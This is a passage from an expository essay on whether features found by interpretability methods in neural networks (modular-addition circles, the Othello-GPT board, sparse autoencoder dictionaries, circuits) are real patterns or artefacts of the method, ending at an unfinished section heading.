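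Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then compared hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm. The evidence for the disc is strong, but calling the algorithms "the same" slightly overstates the result. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs. The similarity was 99 per cent in their pizza network and 33 per cent in their clock network. In the later comparison, the two kinds of network overlapped on this measure, but their distributions still differed considerably. Some units in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a term that depends on $a+b$, as the clock requires. It would be more accurate to say that these networks mostly use the pizza algorithm but also do a little multiplication.

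The original account of the pizza algorithm also had a gap. To find the sum, the network has to double the angle of the midpoint. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this step only by listing its outputs for every possible input. Such a list shows that the step happens, but it is a bit map, recording each case without explaining how the network does the doubling.

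McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had a different reason for grouping clocks and pizzas together. They compared both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but each circle still narrows the answer down to numbers that lie near each other on it, and several circles together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out this procedure, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

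At that level of description, the two networks would share an algorithm even if one of them were a perfect clock. Millhouse's two calculators also share an algorithm if "add up copies of 7" counts as an algorithm. So we have to say how detailed a description we mean before we ask whether two networks do the same thing. We can then answer the question by examining their activations.

There is also a good case that the frequencies meet Ladyman and Ross's requirement that a real pattern be indispensable for prediction. McCracken and colleagues derived from their account that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus would roughly double the number of frequencies. They found logarithmic growth in networks of several designs. One could predict each network by running it, but nobody could state what the networks have in common without mentioning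 frequencies. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for why the numbers form closed curves. If a network has learned that the order and grouping of the numbers do not matter, its representations have to lie on a closed helix, a circle winding through more dimensions.

Millhouse's criterion is also easy to meet here. The map needs a frequency, a rule for picking out the units that have it, and the formula for a midpoint, all of which fit into a short program.

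### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a disc's colour can change many times during a game. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a network with about 25 million weights, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board.

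Li and colleagues then trained 64 non-linear probes, each to classify one square as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the probes' error rate was 26.2 per cent on an untrained network and 1.7 per cent on the trained one, while linear probes did hardly better than chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, rather than the network, had computed the board. This worry is serious because the moves completely determine the board, so anyone able to replay the game could work out the board from any activations that preserve the list of moves.

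In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could recover the board state after all if the pieces were labelled "mine" and "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. A black piece is then "mine" when Black is about to move and "theirs" when White is.

| Disc | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | White |
| Theirs | White | Black |

Suppose the network stores two facts along separate directions: $m$, which is 1 for "mine" and 0 for "theirs", and $t$, which is 1 if Black is to move and 0 if White is. A linear probe for black discs computes $um + vt + q$ for some fixed $u$, $v$ and $q$. This must be positive for the two black cells of the table, so $u + v + q > 0$ and $q > 0$, and adding these gives $u + v + 2q > 0$. It must be negative for the two white cells, so $u + q < 0$ and $v + q < 0$, and adding these gives $u + v + 2q < 0$.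 No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, although a program that has $m$ and $t$ needs only one more step to find the colour.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) repeated the comparison on eight positions from each of 1,000 random games. For every reading, he asked how well someone could do without calculating any flips, by assuming that each disc keeps the colour it had when placed.

| Way of finding a square's state | Accuracy |
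|---|---|
| Always guess the most common state | 46% |
| Ignore all flips | About 80% |
| Linear probe, black or white | 74.5% |
| Non-linear probe, black or white | 89.2% |
| Linear probe, mine or theirs | 98.6% |

Ignoring flips gives an accuracy above 74.5 per cent, so a probe that scores 74.5 per cent is not good evidence that the network represents the colours. When a probe beats this baseline, Garg divides its improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" achieves 92 per cent of the possible improvement, and the non-linear probe for colours only 45 per cent. He calls these figures lower bounds, because his probes had less training data than the original ones.

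The board does not clearly pass Millhouse's test just because a linear probe can read it, since the probe takes many bits to specify. Linear probes with three outputs for each of 64 squares, on a layer of 512 units, have 98,304 weights, or nearly 800,000 bits at eight bits per weight. A program that works out the board from the moves by applying the rules of Othello might be a few thousand characters long, or some tens of thousands of bits. If only the length of the map mattered, the list of moves would instantiate the board better than the network does.

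Millhouse compares the length of the map with the complexity of the model. This counts against the list of moves, because its map has to contain all the rules. But the probe is also longer than the rules. A possible defence is that most of the probe's bits only specify where the network stores the board, which depends on the random numbers at the start of training. If the later layers use the board to choose moves, their weights must already contain its location, much as an operating system's table records where a program's variables are. A map that looked up the location in those weights could be far shorter than the probe, but someone would have to write such a map to show this.

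Another defence is to measure how much computation the map does rather than how long it is. A linear probe adds up 512 products for each possible state, however many flips there have been, while the short program has to replay the whole game. This seems closer to why researchers trust linear probes, which is that a weighted sum can't play Othello, not that it takes few bits to describe. Logical depth measures a program's running time, so Ladyman and Ross may have had good reason to choose depth over length.

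Li and colleagues also edited the activations so that the probes read a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on that board. Nanda and his colleagues got the same effect by moving the activations along the linear directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the original finding with an analogy. Suppose you are playing a board game and hear calls that are nearly always legal moves in it. You then discover two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. If swapping some of the seeds changed the calls, you would know that the caller was using the grid.

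These edits help to show what the internal board is indispensable for. In Garg's test, the network predicted a legal move in 99.94 per cent of positions, which anyone who knows the rules could have forecast without looking inside it. The rules alone would not let you predict what the network does after an edit, because the edit changes the internal board but not the list of moves. You could find out by running the edited network, just as you could predict a glider by updating every cell. But the prediction that the network will play legally on the edited board covers a great many edits at once.

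The pattern also appears in other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) mentions later work that found linear representations of the board even in transformers with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* covers seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and presents further evidence that models trained on Othello moves learn the layout of the board.

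Sparse autoencoders have been less successful. One report, cited in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), is titled "Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT". Linear probes can read the board almost perfectly, so a board feature's absence from an autoencoder's dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it. A different dictionary might have included more of these features, and researchers need some way to choose between dictionaries.

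### Choosing a dictionary by its length

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility, Dennett's test for patterns. They argue that networks do well on new inputs to the extent that they have learned such structure from their training data. They don't think every compression is an explanation, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

Taken literally, the definition does not favour features. For one game of 59 moves, the activations after each of Othello-GPT's eight layers come to about 240,000 numbers, or 3.9 million bits at 16 bits each. The weights take about 400 million bits, but anyone who has the weights can recalculate all the activations from the moves, which take about 350 bits a game. After some 100 games, sending the weights and the moves takes fewer bits than sending the activations, even without a list of features. The same problem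 arises for gliders, since the first state of a Life grid and the rule already give its complete history. The case for features has to be that they are shorter than the bit map and let people predict things they could not easily calculate.

Description length is more useful for comparing one dictionary with another. In 2024 Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed judging sparse autoencoders this way. The description length is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the dictionary once and, for each input, the names and strengths of the active items and the corrections that restore the activations to a chosen precision. The figures below are invented and assume a layer of 512 units at eight bits per number.

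| Dictionary | Bits for the dictionary | Bits per input | Total for 100,000 inputs | Total for 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bit map) | 0 | 4,096 | 410 million | 4,096 million |
| 1,000 items | 4 million | 2,140 | 218 million | 2,144 million |
| 16,000 items | 66 million | 1,940 | 260 million | 2,006 million |
| One item for every input | 4,096 per input | 17 to 20 | 411 million | 4,116 million |

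The last dictionary describes every input with a single item and needs no corrections, but it only moves the bit map into the codebook, as naming Dennett's six frames A to F would. Because the total length includes the codebook, choosing the shortest total excludes this dictionary without a separate judgment that it is uninformative.

The comparison between 1,000 and 16,000 items is harder to interpret. Larger dictionaries often show feature splitting, in which several finer items, such as "Tuesday", replace a coarser one, such as "day of the week". Description length provides a principled basis for choosing between the coarse and fine versions, which Williams and colleagues say researchers lack. It favours splitting an item if this shortens the corrections by more than the extra items add to the description. But in the table the larger dictionary gives a shorter total description only after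 about 307,000 inputs, and a different precision would change that number. The network stays the same as more inputs are collected, so it would be strange to say that "Tuesday" becomes one of its features once there are enough of them.

Counting corrections also treats all errors of the same size alike, although a large variation in the activations may have no effect on what the network does and a small one may decide the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness has the same weakness if the match with the activations counts only size. Causal abstraction avoids this problem because researchers judge a swap by what the network does next. Using description length to propose features and swaps to test them therefore seems better than relying on either alone.

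Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of features to find. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules without asking which division is correct. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors a unique "real" structure. They are probably right that there is no unique structure, but several divisions can be real at once, just as the bulge at the equator and the tides are both real patterns in the height of the sea. A researcher who wants to know how a network handles dates can choose to work with one item for all the days of the week or one for each day. If she changes the "Tuesday" item and the network then gives the wrong day for tomorrow, she has found a pattern in the network that exists independently of her choice of items.

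## How can a network's own structure be told from an artefact of the method?

Suppose a researcher finds a "Tuesday" item in a network, and changing it makes the network give the wrong day for tomorrow. This can be evidence that the network uses the item to keep track of the day, but how strong the evidence is depends on how she found the item. If her interpretation map was flexible enough, she could have got the same result from a network that had learned nothing.

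### Swaps that work in untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a theorem to this effect about causal abstraction. In the version they study, a map turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the proposed algorithm. Researchers swap those numbers between runs and then turn the list back into activations. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. According to the theorem, a map with a perfect score exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

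- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as all finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The second and third conditions show how such a map can work. Because different inputs always leave different activations, the map can identify the input behind any set of activations. After a swap, the map itself can carry out the algorithm, using the numbers from the two runs to calculate the output. It can then produce activations that make the rest of the network give that output.

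This map also gets swaps right, unlike Putnam's map for the rock. It is closer to Chalmers's map for the keystroke recorder, because the second condition guarantees that every layer holds a full record of the input.

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real networks. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only those with at least 160 million had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps scored 100 per cent on untrained versions of every model. An untrained model can't name the right person by itself, so if it does so after every swap,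 the map must be supplying the answer.

In another experiment, a small network had to compare two pairs of number lists and decide whether the pairs either both matched or both differed. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent on an untrained version. On the trained version, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network makes its comparisons early. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers, so they gave no evidence of where the comparisons happen. One algorithm, which copies the first list before doing anything else, scored about 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, not to the network.

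One remedy is to allow only linear maps. For the 410-million-weight model, a non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start. A linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. But networks may store some information non-linearly. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc is "mine or theirs" separately from whose turn it is, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps might conclude that it does not represent which discs are black. Linear maps can also contribute to the score themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the model did without any swaps. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they have no formal argument for them.

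Millhouse would count a map's length against it, but that does not clearly favour linear maps, which can also be far longer than the algorithm. Non-linear maps with only one or two layers reached perfect scores on the same model as its training went on. The kind of map had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the model. We can therefore learn more by using the same kind of map on a trained and an untrained network than by deciding in advance which maps to allow.

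### Words that survive random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders fitted to trained and untrained networks. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they also made untrained versions with either its original starting weights or random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. They trained the autoencoders on activations from 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

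The results were scored using 100 items picked at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1, a large language model with 70 billion weights, wrote a description of what each item responds to. It was then given texts with some words marked and used only the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The scores for trained and untrained versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

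One item in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", and another to "papers". This happens because each token enters the network as a fixed list of numbers, and random weights scramble that list in the same way every time, so the word leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list every time it appeared, and the descriptions did little better than chance.

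The "trainers" item is a real pattern in the untrained network's activations. It helps describe those activations and predicts them for new texts. It would be an artefact only if someone presented it as something the network had learned. The perytons were artefacts in the same sense.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each item. In trained networks, items in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in untrained networks they kept responding to one token or a few. Only the trained networks had items that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. So training does add structure that autoencoders can find, but the average score doesn't show it. Karvonen and colleagues had reported in 2024 that autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones.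 Heap and colleagues suggest that text is different because its concepts often coincide with rare words, whereas a concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in chess.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They tested the language models Gemma 2 (two billion weights) and Llama 3 (eight billion). In one baseline, the directions in the dictionary stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only a limited distance. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each item stayed random. All three baselines scored close to ordinary autoencoders.

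| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading chosen concepts from a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random. An autoencoder with fixed directions still learns when to activate each item, which is what the descriptions are about. In the baseline with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. At 0.8, only 64 per cent of a direction's squared length lies along the starting direction, so training can still choose the other 36 per cent. The table therefore shows that a researcher can't use these scores to prove that the directions in her dictionary are the network's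 own, but it doesn't show that a random dictionary is as good as a learned one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose underlying directions they knew. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and gave the autoencoders a dictionary of the right size. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

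When all the directions were equally common, the best type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another type recovered only three of the 3,200, yet still rebuilt about two-thirds of the variation in the same data. An autoencoder can therefore describe activations fairly well with directions that played no part in producing them. Real activations may not be sums of fixed directions at all, in which case there would be no true set of directions to recover.

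### Nine dictionaries for one layer

Researchers can also check whether a method gives the same result when it is repeated from a different random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had 32,768 items. A program matched each item in one autoencoder with an item in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted an item as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared directions or the weights that activate it, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

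By this standard the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their items. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 items for a layer of Llama 3 shared 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training made them overlap more. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results than the newer type used for these figures.

A match rate of 42 per cent is far higher than chance would produce. Activations in this layer have 768 dimensions. Among 32,768 directions drawn at random in that space, the one closest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16, so thousands of matches above 0.7 must reflect something in the activations.

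The other 58 per cent are harder to interpret. The network may have many more features than one dictionary can hold, but the dictionaries are not random samples from a pool of equally likely features. If they were, each item would have a 42 per cent chance of turning up in any other dictionary, and only about 1.3 per cent of items ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all of eight others. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the items in each had no match in the other eight. Some items turn up almost every time, and many others depend on the starting values.

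An item found in only one dictionary may still describe something real. One unshared item responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was accurate, yet its closest partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of just 0.10. The second autoencoder may have divided up legal citations differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of features that the network "truly" uses. That seems right about the dictionary as a whole, but researchers still have to test whether each item belongs to the network.

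### One network with 45,543 explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two inputs and two layers of three units, and it had learned the function "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers when the rest of the network was removed. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that matched the activations, and found 45,543, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

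They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for placements of it in the network that passed swap tests. They tried only two of the 56 ways that simple gates can produce "exclusive or" within the depth they allowed, and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each. In a larger set of experiments, increasing the number of units per layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement that passed the swap tests.

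Many of these explanations do not contradict each other. For example, an even simpler network has three units, A, B and C. A and B each add the two inputs, and C is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is A + B − 4C, and the network answers 1 if this is above one half.

| Inputs | A | B | C | Output | Output without B | Output without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
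| One of them 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The answers are right in all of the last three columns, so the whole network is a perfect circuit, and so are A with C and B with C. Two researchers who each report one of the smaller circuits are both right, unless one claims that hers is the only circuit. Disabling A would not refute the researcher who reported A with C, since B is enough without it. If there were ten such units instead of two, any one of which was enough, the network would have 1,023 perfect circuits. Redundant units like these could explain much of the growth that Méloux and colleagues observed.

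Other explanations do conflict, but further experiments can settle some of these conflicts. A's value can be 0, 1 or 2. Someone could label it an "or" gate, which is on for 1 and 2, or an "and" gate, which is on only for 2. Both labels correctly group A's values. To find out which grouping the network uses, we can disable B, hold C at 0 and change A by hand. The answer changes when A goes from 0 to 1 but not when it goes from 1 to 2, so in this network A works as an "or" gate.

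A network's behaviour can also help distinguish its structure from an artefact of the method. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for edge cases and patterns of breakdown typical of a particular algorithm. One example is the pizza algorithm's failures with a single circle.

Simplicity is less help. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, it could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that we should reject an explanation because it involves one more unit than its rival. They found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several functions at once, at least up to four. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, which weakens the hope that large networks would have fewer explanations because they have many more tasks to do.

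Dennett would not be alarmed by this, since he allowed several real patterns in the same data. Showing that a structure is not unique takes different evidence from showing that it is not real. A structure is not unique if another description of the network works just as well, and it is an artefact if the method would have produced the same result on a network that lacked it. The random list of sea heights and the perfect scores in untrained language models were artefacts in this sense. The circuits A with C and B with C are not artefacts, because most networks with three units contain neither.

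### Choosing something to compare with

Researchers can test directly whether a method would report a structure even if the network did not have it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the brain scan of a dead fish and proposes similar experiments for neural networks. Its example uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and several components of its activations had a statistically significant correlation with the labels at the 5 per cent level.

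A few components will match by luck, as with the salmon's voxels, and according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, these correlations are unlikely to survive the standard corrections for multiple comparisons. But a probe trained on the same random network also classified new sentences better than chance. This is a harder problem because the probe's success need not be an accident. Random weights preserve traces of words, and a review that contains "awful" is probably negative.

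For this reason, chance performance is often the wrong baseline. Researchers could instead train the same probe on, say, 19 randomised copies of the network. If training the network had made no difference, the probe on the real network would have a one in twenty chance of outperforming all 19 others. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied such a test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker. The Othello board result would do well on this test, since the probes made far fewer errors on the trained network than on an untrained one.

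Some questions need a comparison other than a fully random network. To find out what one layer contributes, researchers can randomise that layer and leave the rest alone. They can also compare copies saved during training to see whether a structure appears when the network gets better at the task. These experiments take little effort with a network, but neuroscientists can't shuffle the connections in a person's brain and scan it again.

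Control tasks test the probe instead of the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving each word an arbitrary label and training the probe to predict those labels. The network can't represent labels made up afterwards, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy and arbitrary labels with 90 per cent. Its success with parts of speech is then weak evidence about the network. If it scored only 60 per cent on the arbitrary labels, the evidence would be much better.

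Testing a probe on arbitrary labels detects memorisation, but it may miss a probe that calculates. A probe that could apply the rules of Othello would fail this test and still work out the board by itself. A better control would be an imaginary game with the same moves but different rules for flipping discs. If a probe could recover the imaginary board from the network's activations as easily as the real one, it would be working out the flips itself.

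Another check is to test a map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its score was near perfect for the familiar names but low for the new ones. The order of two names doesn't depend on which names they are, so a map that had found a general variable for word order should have worked for the new names too. A real pattern must be projectable, and this test applies that requirement to swaps. How demanding the test is depends on how much the new inputs differ from the old ones, since the same kind of map passed easily on new sentences with the old names.

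None of these checks can establish that the network uses the information a probe reads. A probe that beats every baseline may still pick up information that later layers ignore. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, and more data will not correct it. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out what it uses.

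### Does steering show that a feature is real?

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to bring the bridge into unrelated conversations. This technique, called steering, probably provides the most persuasive evidence that features are real. The researchers changed only the activations, and the model's later layers turned the change into sentences about the bridge. Strengthening meaningless activity that someone had merely labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" would not have that effect.

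Successful steering is weaker evidence that a particular dictionary captures the network's own structure. In the table, the partly random baseline was no worse than a trained autoencoder at editing facts. Many slightly different directions may push a model towards the same subject, so steering successfully with one of them does not show that the model normally uses it.

A change can even affect the output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose unit P is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers ignore it. Unit Q is always 0, but later layers would produce praise if it rose to 1. A researcher tests the average of the two units, which is 0.5 for positive reviews and −0.5 for negative ones. During a negative review, she raises the average to 0.5 by adding 1 to each unit. P becomes 0, Q becomes 1, and the model produces praise. She seems to have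 found where the model stores the review's sentiment, although neither unit normally carries that information to the output.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over cases of this kind. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such interventions can misrepresent how a network works, because they activate dormant pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. Both sides have a point. Changing the average of P and Q does change the model's behaviour, so an engineer who wants more praise can use it. But the average is an artefact if she offers it as an explanation of what the model does with ordinary reviews. She could test that explanation by changing P and Q separately and by checking whether Q ever changes when she doesn't intervene.

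An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. If researchers disable part of a network and nothing changes, they can't conclude that the part was doing nothing, because another part may have taken over, as B does for A.

### The same structure in separate networks

If training gives two networks the same structure from different random starting weights, the structure is unlikely to be an accident of either one. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, says we should expect networks of different designs to converge in this way if they discover real patterns. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite work from 2024 as evidence that different designs can arrive at similar representations.

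Futrell and Mahowald also think that linguists have already identified many of the real patterns in language, such as the way words group into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. They argue that anyone who wants to understand how a language model handles language will have to use such concepts "or else reinvent them". This is close to Ladyman's idea that real patterns are indispensable to our generalisations. It also predicts that a model trained only on strings of words should represent phrases, which researchers can test. According to Futrell and Mahowald, probes and interventions show that language models do represent structure of this kind, though sometimes wrongly, and that some of it carries over from one language to another.

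Evidence from separate networks needs a baseline too. Two untrained networks given the same text will represent some of the same inputs as similar, because both preserve traces of the same words. The comparison should therefore measure how much more alike two networks become through training. The networks that do modular addition are a clear case, because they place the numbers at random before training and on circles afterwards.

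Networks that learn from the same data may also converge on the same structure because it is in the data. That does not make the structure an artefact of the method. Othello moves depend on the state of the board, so keeping track of the board would help a network predict them. Convergence is then evidence of both a pattern in the games and a matching pattern in the networks, but only experiments on the networks can confirm the second.

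Lack of convergence between networks shows less than convergence does. Millhouse's two calculators use different methods, and each method is real in the calculator that uses it. Likewise, a dictionary item found in one network but not in another isn't necessarily an artefact, because the networks themselves may differ.

Researchers can apply these tests to much broader claims. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues discussed the verbalizable representations of language models, roughly those that a model can put into words, as a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of the human mind in which many specialised processes share access to a small amount of information. A suitable baseline for these representations would be other directions in the same trained network that are just as active but that the model can't report. An untrained network would be too weak a baseline, because it can't put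 anything into words.

If there is a workspace, changing something the model can report should affect many different tasks, including tasks not used to find it. Changing the other directions by the same amount should affect fewer tasks. Accurate reports alone would not show that there is a workspace, since a model could have a separate route for reporting each kind of information. Broad effects alone would not show it either, because a large change to almost any direction can disrupt many tasks. Finding the same arrangement in models from several companies would make it less likely that it depends on how one of them was trained, though a workspace that only one model had would still be a real pattern in that model.

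## Can a pattern in a model's behaviour be real without a matching part inside?

English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", with "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys". Language models mostly do the same. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that grammatical structure would be real even if researchers searched brains and networks thoroughly and found nothing in either that does the job of "subject". *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries and a reply. The question of whether a pattern can be real without a matching part inside also arises for beliefs.

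### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald take grammar to be a pattern in linguistic behaviour, which includes what people and networks produce and which words they predict will come next. Their argument follows Dennett's about belief. Someone might predict every word from neurons or activations, but only with an enormous amount of detail. A description that uses terms such as "grammatical subject" is short and covers both people and networks. Futrell and Mahowald expect the underlying processes to be messy and to match such terms only roughly.

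Finding this pattern in a network takes some care. GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The first is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect verb after the same opening words. In one set of sentences, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time the subject was plural and 79 per cent of the time when it was singular. People get 85 per cent right on this task.

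With 100 sentences of each kind, a plain record of which verb GPT-2 favoured takes 200 bits. Someone who has the sentences and the rule that verbs agree with their subjects needs only about 74 bits to record the exceptions. Stating the rule also takes some bits, but it covers any number of further sentences without getting longer.

A cruder rule, that a verb agrees with the nearest noun before it, also works for many English sentences. To test which rule networks learn, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained language models on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets", but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Both rules fit such text equally well, but they give different verbs after "The key to the cabinets". The networks favoured "is", as the subject rule predicts.

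No sentence in the training text had a verb that agreed with a distant subject, so the networks could not have copied the answer. The subject rule is therefore projectable to a new kind of sentence. The text alone did not guarantee this result. Futrell and Mahowald mention earlier networks that learned from the same data to turn statements into questions but picked up a rule about word order instead. The experiment also does not show how a network finds the subject.

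### In the language or in the head?

Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask in their commentary whether these patterns are in linguistic output or in cognition. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky want to explain what goes on in speakers' minds, whereas engineers build language models to predict the next word. A model could be very good at finding patterns in text without using the patterns that speakers use.

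Some critics go further and say that a language model describes only its training text. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that training discourages memorisation and so forces a model to generalise. A JPEG file, by contrast, compresses one picture and is better the more closely it reproduces that picture. If a language exists outside any one speaker's head, it determines all the texts that people could produce in it, and a model can be a model of the language. The experiment by Ahuja and colleagues supports this reply, since sentences with a distant subject were missing from the training text but are good English.

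Nefdt and Ladyman's question may have more than one answer. Agreement can be a pattern in English texts, in the probabilities that a network gives to verbs, and in what happens in a speaker's brain. A pattern in one of these kinds of data may be missing from another, just as cell divisions can form a tree when gene histories do not. The experiments on networks provide evidence about verb probabilities. They can suggest what to look for in speakers' brains, but they cannot establish what is there.

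Nefdt and Ladyman also doubt that Futrell and Mahowald have the levels in the right order. In the Game of Life, simple rules for cells produce complicated objects, such as gliders, at a higher level. Futrell and Mahowald instead put the tidy rules of grammar above a messy network. If Life is the right comparison, formal grammar could be the simple base from which the statistics of everyday speech emerge.

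Futrell and Mahowald answer that belief is a better comparison. Dennett pointed out that people believe things they have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, yet we can predict what people would say if asked.

This is a good reply, because none of the criteria for real patterns requires the lower level to be simpler than the higher one. Networks also resemble Life in that each unit follows a simple rule. But the rules of Life can be stated in a few sentences, while a large network's behaviour depends on billions of weights for which nobody has a short description.

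The comparison with belief still leaves open how speakers produce sentences. They might apply a grammar and occasionally slip because their memory is limited, or the regularities might emerge from many smaller habits. The processes that produced Dennett's two sets of bar pictures differed in a similar way, yet the pictures looked much alike. Nefdt and Ladyman allow that people might have both a formal grammar and statistical habits. They also suggest that linguists may need several incompatible models for different purposes, as climate scientists do.

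### Can researchers find the algorithm?

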